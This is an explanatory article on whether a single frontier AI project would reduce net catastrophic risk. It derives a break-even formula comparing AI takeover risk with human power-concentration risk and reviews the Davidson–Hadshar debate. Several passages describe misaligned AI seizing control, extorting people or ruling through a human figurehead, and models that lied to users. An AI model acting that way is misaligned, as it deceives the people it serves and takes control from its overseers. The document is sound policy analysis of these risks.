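# When a single national or international frontier AI project would do more good than harm: break-even probabilities

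## What a single frontier AI project would be, and the two dangers it trades

A single frontier AI project is a proposed arrangement in which only one organization in a country or bloc of countries may train frontier AI systems from scratch. Frontier systems are the most capable that exist at a given time. Supporters usually picture one government, or several together, running the project or supervising it closely. At present several private companies compete at the frontier, and some openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI.

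Companies that race each other may cut corners on safety and build AI that nobody can control. A single project with a monopoly would ease the competitive pressure, but it would also give the people who run it a technology that no one else could match. Many people in this debate fear both outcomes but disagree about which risk a single project would change more.

### What counts as centralization

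*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes two ways to create a single project: merging all existing developers, or shutting down all but the leader. Either would need heavy US government involvement. This could go as far as effective nationalization, though Davidson and Hadshar think looser forms of control are more likely.

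AI systems are developed in several stages, so we still need to specify which stage only the single project would carry out. Davidson and Hadshar choose pre-training, and call development centralized when just one project does it. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. They have it repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a general-purpose model, which developers then fine-tune into a chatbot or a coding agent by training it further on examples and on rewards for good performance. Frontier pre-training requires computing clusters that few organizations can afford and that are hard to hide, which makes it a natural stage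 for a government to restrict to one project.

On this definition, a centralized world could still contain many AI companies. Davidson and Hadshar sketch a version in which the project only pre-trains models and tests their safety, and must share models close to its best with private firms that fine-tune them and sell access. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a similar arrangement but raises the concern that deciding which firms get access, and on what terms, would still be a single point of control.

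The definition also has a weakness, because much of what recent models can do comes from training after pre-training. If a firm could reach the frontier by intensively training an older base model, a monopoly on pre-training would not be a monopoly on frontier AI, and a law meant to create one would have to cover the later stages too.

The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher raised a sharper objection in a comment on the note. If the government leaves several firms in business but regulates them strictly enough to stop a race, he argued, then some central body is deciding who may train which models, when, and by what methods. Scher would call that centralization. Davidson and Hadshar replied that rules which enforce safety practices or set conditions for new training runs do not count as centralization. They expect the best versions of a world with several projects to include such rules,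 and they want to reserve the word for one project having sole control of the technology.

Each side is right about one of the two dangers. If five firms all needed a license before training a significantly more capable model, the licensing body could hold all five back for a year, and a firm that hurried would gain little. This would be close to the effect of a single project on racing. But the licensing body could only forbid training, and would hold no weights and run no models. An official who wanted to use frontier AI to seize power would need help from at least one of the firms, while the others had comparable systems and staff who knew what to look for. Strict licensing may therefore provide much of the safety benefit of a single project while concentrating less power, which makes it the hardest alternative for supporters of a single project to beat. Scher thinks it probably won't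 be available, because he expects attempts to regulate away the race to go badly. Much of the disagreement about single projects is about what regulators can manage.

The effects of a single project also depend on where developers are located. Davidson and Hadshar write about "western" development but treat it as nearly the same as American development, partly because most of Google DeepMind's data centers are in the United States. They also assume that AGI is near enough that no plausible developer exists outside the US and China. One American project would therefore end the race among American companies but leave the race with China in place. If Western developers were spread over more countries, merging them would bring more benefit, because regulation works poorly across borders, but also more harm, because the merger would concentrate more power.

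### The two catastrophes

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can happen because training rewards behavior, and more than one goal can produce good behavior during training. In today's systems, misalignment often leads to mistakes that people can find and correct. In the extreme case, called a misalignment catastrophe or AI takeover, AI systems permanently take control from humanity or destroy it.

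Some of this risk would exist even if only one careful organization in the world were working on AI, because the technical problem may be hard. The rest is race-driven risk, which exists because developers hurry to beat rivals. A company that spends six extra months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a company that doesn't, and it faces the same pressure not to stop when a test turns up something alarming. Davidson and Hadshar think the worst time to hurry is between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger first becomes existential and safety work is most valuable. A single project could take its time during that interval without a domestic competitor overtaking it. This is the main reason to expect centralization to lower the risk of AI takeover, though rivalry with China could undo some or all of the gain.

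In a power-concentration catastrophe, or human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI that follows their instructions to gain lasting control over a country or the world. Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials. AI that can do their work removes that check. In the extreme case, the person or group gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. Davidson usually quantifies this as control of more than 99 percent of economic output, with the ability to keep it indefinitely.

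A single project would raise this risk because it would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and no rival with similar systems to expose or resist it. It would also be closer to the government. Davidson and Hadshar point out that there is only one President, so the White House can form much closer ties with one project than with five.

A competitive industry also carries some risk of human takeover. A leading company might pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer mattered, and a few individuals already make decisions of great consequence. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of frontier companies, who can release a powerful model on their own judgment, with a US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The harm from a single project is therefore the *extra* risk of human takeover it creates compared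 with a competitive industry. Its benefit is the misalignment risk it removes compared with that industry, which is not the whole risk, because a developer with no rivals can still fail to align its models.

### Four ways to organize frontier AI

Competition under regulation is the option closest to present practice. New York has a modest version. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), the state has begun registering AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These rules keep the state informed about what developers are doing, but they fall far short of the licensing that Scher and Davidson were arguing about. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues propose a much more demanding version. They expect the present race to end in extinction or an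 irreversible concentration of power, but they would slow development without centralizing it in a single project. Their plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

The second option, a US government project, has the most familiar precedent, the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. The analogy fits badly in one respect, because the wartime project absorbed Britain's smaller bomb program but mostly built an effort that had barely existed, whereas an AI project would have to take over or close a large commercial industry.

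A bigger difficulty is that the commission wanted a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology, while people who favor a single project for safety reasons want it so that developers can stop racing. The same institution could serve either purpose, but one that Congress founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause than a private company would.

Third, a coalition of democracies could build frontier AI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines none of them could easily afford alone. Another design borrows from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. CERN shows that states can pool money and scientists for decades, but it shows less about control, since it does no military work, publishes its results and has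 never had a monopoly on its field. Smaller countries have their own reason to be interested. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, and argues that together they can keep some technological agency. That is a more modest aim than running the world's only frontier project, which would almost certainly require the United States to join the coalition.

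The last option is one project for the whole world, under the United Nations or a similar body. Its precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to the UN for an international authority to control dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the two countries built separate arsenals. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note asked why there should not be one global AI project, and the first reply was that the US and China seemed very unlikely to agree to it. Another participant thought the case for merging the American and Chinese efforts was still stronger in principle than the case for merging the American ones, because nobody can regulate a race between the two powers the way Washington can regulate one among its own companies. But a merger with China would remove most of the security benefits, since China is the main party from which an American project would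 guard its weights.

### The nationalization debate of 2026

Public debate about government control of AI intensified in 2026, after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies. Trump administration officials held early talks with companies about government shareholdings. By July, according to Mike Masnick (2026), President Trump was planning to meet the heads of AI companies about taking a financial stake, and OpenAI was reportedly discussing a government share of 5 percent. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) went furthest in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, arguing that the government should seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. It would do so under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national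 defense.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that both replace market discovery with political choice, and that broad taxes and generally applicable regulation would deal with the legitimate concerns at a lower cost.

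Most of this debate is about who should own AI companies, which is a different question from how many projects there should be. If a government held half the shares of five competing developers, there would still be five competing developers. Its stake might even make them less independent of the state, and so less of a check on it, without ending the race between them. A government could also create a monopoly by licensing a single private firm, without buying a share in it. Support for nationalization is therefore weak evidence of support for a single project, and Thierer's economic case against state ownership is not enough to compare the two catastrophic risks.

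As of December 2026, no government has merged its leading AI developers or closed all but one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build models at or near the frontier, and Chinese developers compete with them. Washington was active on AI in 2026 but did not set up a single frontier project. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes more than $5 billion spread over 278 projects that use AI to speed up scientific research, with no central effort to build a frontier model. Four officials lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is named after the administration's preferred term for AI of every kind and has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The White House accord that companies signed in September is voluntary.

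The choice therefore depends on how much a single project would change each risk. Someone who believes that racing is dangerous can still oppose a single project if it would remove little of that danger, and someone who believes that a monopoly on frontier AI invites tyranny can still support one if the alternative is a much larger chance of losing control to AI. The question is how much of the risk of AI takeover a single project would have to remove to outweigh a given increase in the risk of human takeover.

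## How to calculate the break-even point

Nobody knows how likely an AI takeover is, but we can calculate how likely it would have to be for a single project to be worth the extra risk of human takeover. Economists call this break-even or threshold analysis. They take the quantity that is hardest to estimate, find the value at which two options are equally good, and then ask only whether the true value is higher or lower. People who disagree about the exact risk of AI takeover might still agree that it is above 5 percent, or below 50 percent.

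### Precedents in medicine and regulation

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + B/H). If a drug does nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, it is worth giving once that probability passes 10 percent. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that there are two thresholds when the doctor can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between.

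A later version of the threshold model comes closer to the problem of a single AI project, which might prevent one catastrophe but might cause another. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) considered patients already known to be at risk of a bad event, such as a second blood clot, and asked how high that risk must be before preventive treatment is worthwhile. The threshold is the treatment's chance of causing harm, multiplied by how bad the patient considers that harm relative to the event, and divided by the share of the risk that the treatment removes. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80 percent of clots but causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients, and a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a clot without it is above 2.5 percent.

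US regulators use break-even analysis when they can't put a number on an important cost or benefit. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, recommends it. That edition is current again, after an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) told the office to reinstate it in place of the 2023 edition. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs. The Transportation Department went ahead anyway, partly because some of the drivers who back over small children are the children's own parents, and the standard value of a life leaves out what those parents go through. In break-even analysis, the question is whether the benefits that nobody could price were worth enough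 to cover that shortfall.

In other cases the missing number is a probability. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposal to require passports or similar documents from people entering the United States by land. Nobody knew how much terrorism the rule would prevent. They divided its annual cost by the expected annual loss from terrorism, and found that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 7 to 13 percent. If the expected loss were half as large, the required percentage would double. They cautioned that such a figure is only what a rule needs to achieve, and whether it will do so is a separate and usually harder question.

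Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when officials can at least put an upper or lower bound on the unknown quantity, or compare it with something they have already valued. Neither method helps much with AI takeover, because neither it nor anything like it has ever happened. For such cases, Sunstein recommends "conditional justification", in which officials identify the information they lack and specify the conditions under which the policy would be worth its costs. The formula below does this for a single frontier project.

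### The formula

The model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. It has five inputs:

- *a* is the probability of an AI takeover with several projects.
- *r* is the share of *a* that a single project would remove. If *a* is 20 percent and *r* is 30 percent, a single project lowers the risk to 14 percent. If a single project would make AI takeover more likely, *r* is negative.
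- *c* is the probability of a human takeover with several projects, given that no AI takeover happens.
- *d* is the number of percentage points that a single project adds to *c*.
- *w* is how bad a human takeover is relative to an AI takeover, which counts as 1. If *w* is 0.5, a human takeover is half as bad.

With several projects, there is a probability *a* of losing 1. If that doesn't happen, there is a probability *c* of losing *w*. The expected loss is therefore

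a + (1 − a)cw

With one project, *a* becomes a(1 − r) and *c* becomes c + d, so the expected loss is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a(1 − r))(c + d)w

To compare them, subtract the second from the first. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

ra − racw − wd(1 − a(1 − r))

A single project is better when this is positive, or in other words when

ra(1 − wc) > wd(1 − a(1 − r))

The left side is the benefit of a single project. The project reduces the risk of AI takeover by *ra*, but each percentage point of reduction is worth slightly less than a full point, because a world that avoids AI takeover may still suffer a human takeover. The right side is the harm, which is the added risk of human takeover, weighted by how bad that would be. This harm counts only in worlds where AI has not already taken over.

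Solving for *a* gives the break-even misalignment risk, *a\**:

a* = wd / [r(1 − wc) + wd(1 − r)]

Suppose *c* is 10 percent, *r* is 30 percent, *d* is 5 points, and the two catastrophes are equally bad. Then *a\** is about 16 percent. If *a* is actually 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.28 with several projects and about 0.27 with one, so the single project is slightly better. If *a* is 10 percent, the losses are 0.19 and 0.21, and the single project is worse.

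When all the risks are small, *a\** is roughly wd/r, which has the same form as the threshold that Djulbegovic and colleagues derived for preventive treatment. Under this approximation, a single project is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of AI takeover by more percentage points than it raises the risk of human takeover, after adjusting for how bad each one is. The approximation fails for larger risks, so the cases below use the full formula.

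The formula works only if *wc* is less than 1. If *c* is 10 percent, it fails for anyone who thinks a human takeover would be at least ten times as bad as an AI takeover. That person would have no reason to prevent AI takeovers, because the worlds that avoided one would be at least as bad on average.

### Worked cases

In all of these cases *c* is 10 percent.

| Badness of human takeover (*w*) | Share of AI takeover risk removed (*r*) | Human takeover risk added (*d*) | Break-even AI takeover risk (*a\**) |
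|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5 points | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 10 points | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 5 points | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 56% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 5 points | 8% |

Even when the two catastrophes are equally bad, *a\** ranges from 16 to 56 percent across these values of *r* and *d*, none of which is extreme. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 25 percent should support the single project in the top row and oppose it in the next three.

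By contrast, *c* makes little difference. In the top row, lowering *c* from 10 percent to 1 percent moves the break-even point from 16 to 15 percent, and raising *c* to 30 percent moves the break-even point to 20 percent. So believing that human takeover is quite likely either way is only a weak reason to oppose a single project.

The calculation can also run the other way, as it did for LaTourrette and Willis. Given a value of *a*, the share of AI takeover risk that a single project must remove is

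r* = wd(1 − a) / [a(1 − w(c + d))]

If *w* is 1 and *d* is 5 points, the project breaks even by removing 6 percent of the risk of AI takeover when *a* is 50 percent, 24 percent when *a* is 20 percent, and 53 percent when *a* is 10 percent, the upper end of what Davidson and Hadshar believe. If *a* is 10 percent and *d* is 10 points, the project would have to remove more than 100 percent of the risk, so even one that made AI takeover impossible would do more harm than good.

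If a single project would not reduce AI takeover risk, *r* is zero, and so is the left side of the inequality. The right side is positive as long as *d* is, since there is some chance of avoiding AI takeover. So no value of *a* below 1 could justify the project. If *r* is negative, a single project makes both catastrophes more likely, and the case against it is stronger. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization might raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, depending largely on how China responds, so *r* could be negative.

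The probability of AI takeover, *a*, therefore doesn't determine on its own whether a single project is worthwhile. Suppose a pessimist about alignment puts *a* at 50 percent, but thinks a single project would remove only 5 percent of that risk and add 10 percentage points to the risk of human takeover. The pessimist's break-even point is 71 percent, so the project isn't worth it. An optimist might put *a* at 10 percent, but think the project would remove 60 percent of that risk and add only 3 percentage points of human takeover risk. The optimist's break-even point is 5 percent, so the project is worth it, even though the optimist thinks AI takeover is five times less likely than the pessimist does.

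Both *r* and *d* also depend on the alternative. Suppose unregulated competition carries a 20 percent risk of AI takeover and a single project carries 14 percent. Then *r* is 30 percent, and with *d* at 5 percentage points the project passes, because the 20 percent risk is above the break-even point of 16 percent. If strict licensing of several firms could lower the risk to 16 percent, the same project would remove only an eighth of the remaining risk. The break-even point would rise to 32 percent, twice the risk under licensing, and the project would fail.

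No single pair of values for *r* and *d* therefore applies to every project. Davidson and Hadshar suspect that good and bad versions of a single project differ more from each other than a single project differs from several projects. If so, the formula is only useful for comparing one particular design with one particular alternative.

### Which takeover comes first?

The formula counts human takeovers only in worlds without an AI takeover, as if AI always had the first chance to take over. If people have the first chance instead, and a successful dictator keeps AI under control from then on, *c* becomes the unconditional probability of a human takeover, and *a* becomes the probability of an AI takeover if no human has seized power.

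If the two catastrophes are equally bad, their order makes no difference, because only the probability that one or the other happens matters. If a human takeover is half as bad as an AI takeover, the order can matter quite a lot. With *r* at 10 percent and *d* at 10 points, the break-even point is 36 percent if the risk of AI takeover comes first and 28 percent if the risk of human takeover does.

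The result for *r* = 0 changes more. If people move first, a single project that did nothing for alignment could still do more good than harm, because some of the dictatorships it caused would prevent AI takeovers. The break-even value of *a* is then *w*. Somebody who thought a human takeover was a tenth as bad as an AI takeover would favor such a project whenever *a* was above 10 percent, even though it made dictatorship more likely.

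This conclusion is strange, and there is good reason to doubt the assumption behind it. In an online exchange about AI-enabled coups, Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would probably be much lower after a successful coup. The coup would end the race inside the country. It would also be evidence that the AI systems were aligned, since they had been able to take over a country and had handed it to the person who gave the orders. But if the systems were that obedient, an AI takeover was probably unlikely even without the coup. Finnveden concluded that coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. This supports the original formula, in which every additional human takeover happens in a world that would otherwise have been fine.

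When challenged, he conceded that a coup in one country might not end a very tight international race, and that a misaligned AI might benefit from keeping a human ruler in place for a while before removing them. So an AI's obedience during a coup is weaker evidence of alignment than it first appears.

Coups could also make AI takeover more likely. Most people would oppose a coup, so its leader could hardly ask them to oversee the AI systems carrying it out and would have to trust the systems instead. Finnveden thinks this would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. A single project that encourages coup attempts therefore loses part of its safety benefit. Suppose *a* is 20 percent, and less racing would cut it by 6 points but extra coup attempts would add 1 back. The true value of *r* is then 25 percent instead of 30. With *d* at 5 points, the break-even point rises from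 16 to 19 percent, so the project is only narrowly worthwhile.

The boundary between the catastrophes can also be unclear. Finnveden gives the example of a leader who believes they are in charge after a coup, while AI systems that are practically guaranteed to end up in control use them as a figurehead. The formula must count this case as only one kind of takeover. It is sensible to classify it by who ends up with lasting control, which makes it an AI takeover. An estimate of *w* should then leave out the chance that the dictator later loses control to AI, since *a* already includes it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about the same double counting in medicine, where doctors can include an illness in both the probability of disease and the value of the outcome.

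### Adding the other effects

A single project would change other things besides the two takeover risks. Call the net loss from all of them *x*, measured on the same scale, so that an *x* of 0.01 is as bad as one extra percentage point of AI takeover risk. If the other effects are good on balance, *x* is negative. The project is now better when

ra(1 − wc) > wd(1 − a(1 − r)) + x

and the break-even point is

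a* = (wd + x) / [r(1 − wc) + wd(1 − r)]

Even a small *x* can change the break-even point substantially. In the top row of the table, an *x* of 0.01 raises it from 16 to 20 percent, and an *x* of −0.01 lowers it to 13 percent. When *r* is 10 percent, the effect is more than twice as large, and the same one-point loss raises the break-even point from 37 to 44 percent. If the other effects favored the project by 5 points, they would cancel the harm from human takeover, and the project would break even with no AI takeover risk.

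Davidson and Hadshar discuss several effects that might go into *x*, and the direction of some is unclear, including the effect on theft of model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might start attacking it sooner. If it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization is more likely to keep models away from weaker groups that would misuse them, for instance to make weapons, than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying to steal them.

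It also isn't clear that a single project would help the United States reach AGI before China. Pooling every company's chips would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might also respond by centralizing too or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. If a single project were slower to develop AI or to sell access to it, people would wait longer for any benefits. Power could also become less widely shared without a human takeover, which would still be a loss.

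Each effect should be counted only once. If thieves sell a model to terrorists who use it to build a weapon, the harm belongs in *x*. If China steals the same model and developers race more recklessly as a result, the added risk of AI takeover belongs in *r*. Delay affects both, since the safety work it allows counts in *r* and the medical advances it postpones count in *x*. Without this rule, a supporter could easily count better security three times, for slowing the race, stopping terrorists and keeping America ahead.

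### When the inputs are themselves guesses

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that break-even analysis makes hard decisions much more rational. Officials use it when they know too little to give a single estimate, and Farber thinks they may also know too little to give reliable upper and lower bounds. The method's simplicity may also make them overconfident. These doubts apply to AI as well, because judging whether the risk of AI takeover is above 16 percent may be as hard as estimating the risk itself, and the 16 percent comes from guesses about *r* and *d*.

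Farber's most useful warning is about unlikely but very bad outcomes. Suppose someone thinks a single project would probably add 2 points to the risk of human takeover, but sees a one in ten chance that its safeguards would fail completely and the risk would rise by 50 points. With *r* at 30 percent and the two catastrophes equally bad, the most likely value of *d* gives a break-even point of 7 percent. But a decision based on expected losses has to use the average value of *d*, 6.8 points, which gives a break-even point of 21 percent, three times as high.

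Averages can also mislead if the inputs are related. Someone unsure how hard alignment is might think there is an even chance that it is fairly easy, with an AI takeover risk of 4 percent, half of which a single project would remove. Otherwise it is hard, the risk is 36 percent, and a single project would remove only a tenth of it, because slowing down doesn't help much when nobody knows what to do with the extra time. On average, *a* is 20 percent and *r* is 30 percent, which would justify a project that adds 5 points of human takeover risk. But because most of the risk is in the case where the project helps least, it would remove only 2.8 of the 20 points overall, so the formula should use an *r* of 14 percent. That raises the break-even point to about 30 percent, above this person's 20 percent estimate of *a*, so the project isn't worth it.

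## The case for one project: fewer gambles, better security, room to pause

The usual argument for a single project is that rival developers hurry, and hurrying is dangerous. Replying to Davidson and Hadshar's note on the online forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher made an argument that would hold even if nobody hurried: every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned AGI, and one misaligned AGI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

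### Each project as a separate gamble

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy civilization. In Scher's version, each ball is a possible AGI, which may or may not be aligned. Alignment research raises the share of aligned balls and cutting corners lowers it, but every developer that builds AGI takes a draw. Scher would like one closely controlled process to do all the drawing. Its operators would inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when they were confident that the next system would be safe.

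Scher's example of the risk per draw is 5 percent. Suppose that five projects each build one AGI, that their failures are independent, and that a single misaligned system is enough for an AI takeover. The chance that all five systems are aligned is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, so the probability of AI takeover, *a*, is 22.6 percent. With one project it is 5 percent. The single project therefore removes 78 percent of the risk, which makes *r* 0.78. For *n* projects that each fail with probability *p*,

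a = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

r = 1 − p/a

When *p* is small, *r* is close to 1 − 1/n. Merging two projects then removes about half of the risk, and merging five removes about four fifths, almost regardless of *p*.

This is much higher than the 10 and 30 percent in the earlier worked cases. If *c* is 10 percent and the two catastrophes are equally bad, the single project would be worthwhile even if it added 16 points to the risk of human takeover. With *d* at 5 points, it would break even if its chance of building a misaligned AGI were 18 percent, more than three times that of the companies it replaced. Supporters may need that margin if the project is poorly led. One commenter on the note expected President Trump to put someone in charge who would ignore the dangers.

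But this result depends heavily on the projects failing independently. Frontier companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in the common method could produce misaligned systems at all of them. If all five projects would fail for the same reasons, five are no more dangerous than one, and *r* is zero. The risks are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. In the table, each project always has a 5 percent chance of failure, part of which comes from a flaw that would make every project fail.

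| Share of each project's risk that is common to all | AI takeover risk with five projects (*a*) | Share removed by a single project (*r*) | Worthwhile if it adds 5 points of human takeover risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 78% | Yes |
| Half | 14.4% | 65% | Yes |
| Four fifths | 8.9% | 44% | No |
| All | 5% | 0% | No |

Common causes weaken the case for a single project by lowering both *a* and *r*, but they change the answer only if they account for most of the risk.

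### Would one misaligned system be enough?

The calculation also assumes that aligned systems couldn't stop a misaligned one. Scher thinks attack is easier than defense. Humans are easy to kill and can't be restored from a copy. They are also easy to threaten, so an AI seeking control might only have to extort a few people. Terrorists often succeed, and assassins have killed about 8 percent of US presidents. In another comment, Scher suggests that superintelligent AI might compress a century of technological progress into five years. Aligned systems would have to find a defense in time against every dangerous invention. With ten such inventions and a 95 percent chance of stopping each, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one defense failed.

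The examples of terrorists and assassins are weak evidence for this. Killing one person, even a well-guarded one, is far easier than taking control of a world defended by equally capable AI. Scher concedes that killing everybody with today's technology would be hard. He also thinks a few defenses would work, but most of them, such as destroying advanced computing clusters or controlling who may use them, seem to him to be forms of centralization.

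Suppose aligned systems would stop a misaligned one half the time, but nothing would stop a misaligned AI built by a monopoly. The risk with five independent projects then falls from 22.6 to 11.3 percent, and *r* falls to 56 percent. With *d* at 5 points, the single project is still slightly better, but it becomes worse if aligned systems would stop a misaligned one more than about 55 percent of the time.

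Hadshar replied that more projects mean more attempts at alignment, and that a misaligned AI without rivals is more worrying than one that coexists with powerful aligned systems. Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40 percent chance of solving it, and so a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the five projects are certain to cause it and the single project is much safer. If one success is enough to prevent catastrophe, the five projects are safe and the single project is the riskier option. Davidson would choose the five.

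### Can one careful developer protect everyone?

Davidson's choice makes sense only if a company that solves alignment can help the companies that haven't. Scher argues that one irresponsible company can endanger everyone, while Davidson thinks a responsible one might prevent that. A responsible company could find and share an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, or develop safety practices cheap enough for its competitors to copy. It could also produce strong experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. Davidson thinks such evidence would be less likely to appear if four of the top five companies closed.

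Scher gave these achievements a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if they happened. But he doubted that a company would share the most valuable one, a working alignment method, because it would be a trade secret. In the year before the exchange, which took place around the end of 2024, the safety research he had seen companies publish mostly had no direct use in their products. Evidence of danger might not help much either. If it led the government to stop other companies, that would already be centralization in many respects. If it only persuaded the leading developers to wait, Scher thought others might catch up in one to three years.

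Davidson replied that even a secret method would be useful. The company could use its aligned AI to examine other developers' systems, or win customers by proving that its own product was safe. Scher expected few customers to care, and guessed that fewer than 500 people could check the proof. Davidson pointed out that customers have a selfish reason to want AI that won't betray them, and that they could rely on a regulator to check it.

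Scher had better evidence for his side in 2025. Several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including Scher, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed this was discouraging, but doubted a typical government-led project would do much better. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

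That ranking fits quite well with how risk accumulates across independent projects. If each project carries a 5 percent risk, six carry a combined risk of 26.5 percent and two carry 9.8 percent. Going from six projects to two therefore removes almost 17 points of risk, while going from two to one removes less than 5. The last merger also eliminates the last competitor, so it probably adds the most to the risk of human takeover. On the same assumptions as before, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.5 points to that risk. Someone convinced by Scher's argument could therefore support merging down to two projects but not to one.

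Davidson expects the good apple to matter more than the bad one for the next few years, but thinks this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. A supporter of a single project could accept this and still want the merger to happen just before that point, provided someone can tell when it is.

### Security against theft

Theft adds to the number of groups gambling, since a thief can train a stolen model further with less care. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three companies, the agency has to divide its effort and may want each model less, so Scher lowers its chance to 33 percent at each company. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. Scher made these numbers up. Under the same assumption about the single project, each company's security would have to cut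 the agency's chance to about 21 percent for the three together to be as safe.

Companies also differ in how seriously they take security, and a thief can target the one with the weakest. That company may also have the worst model, though. Scher assumes in his calculation that all three models are about equally good, which he admits is unrealistic. But if the models differ greatly in quality, the companies are not much of a check on each other, which removes part of the case against a single project.

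Some supporters think the current security situation is already untenable. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to own, fund and guard a national effort, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a private company probably can't withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. He says this defense would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in isolated facilities, and physical protection for data centers, and that only the government can provide some of these.

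Those are good reasons for the government to protect frontier developers, but weaker reasons to merge them. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the relationship might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, separate companies that compete for contracts and do secret work. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and maybe SL5. These are the top two levels on the research organization RAND's security scale, and SL5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. If several companies could reach the level they need, the extra security of a single project wouldn't matter much.

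In Scher's example, a single project would lose its advantage if the heavier attacks that Davidson and Hadshar expect it to face raised the thief's chance of success from 50 to 70 percent. A commenter objected that a model of a given capability is equally worth stealing whoever built it, so the better-defended project should still be safer. The reply was that China would take a merger as a sign that Washington considered AGI decisive and intended to dominate. The commenter noted that a project founded to make AI safe might send a different signal, but Davidson and Hadshar considered one founded to beat China much more likely.

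### The ability to stop

A developer that finds a warning sign needs time to investigate it. Aschenbrenner imagines officials with ambiguous alignment measurements deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months while China may be catching up. With several companies instead of a single project, all of them would have to agree to wait. If each of five companies had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 33 percent of the time. The real chance could be much higher, because companies would watch each other and each might agree to pause if the rest did. But someone would still have to organize the agreement and check that everyone kept it.

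Another commenter on the note also argued that a pause is easier when fewer people have to be convinced, but added that the government could halt several companies at once if it already supervised them closely. Davidson and Hadshar agreed in their reply that a single project might be much easier to stop. A different commenter doubted that supervision would work as well, because most of the technical talent would probably stay at the companies instead of joining the supervisor. The people best able to understand a warning sign would then work for companies with a reason to play it down.

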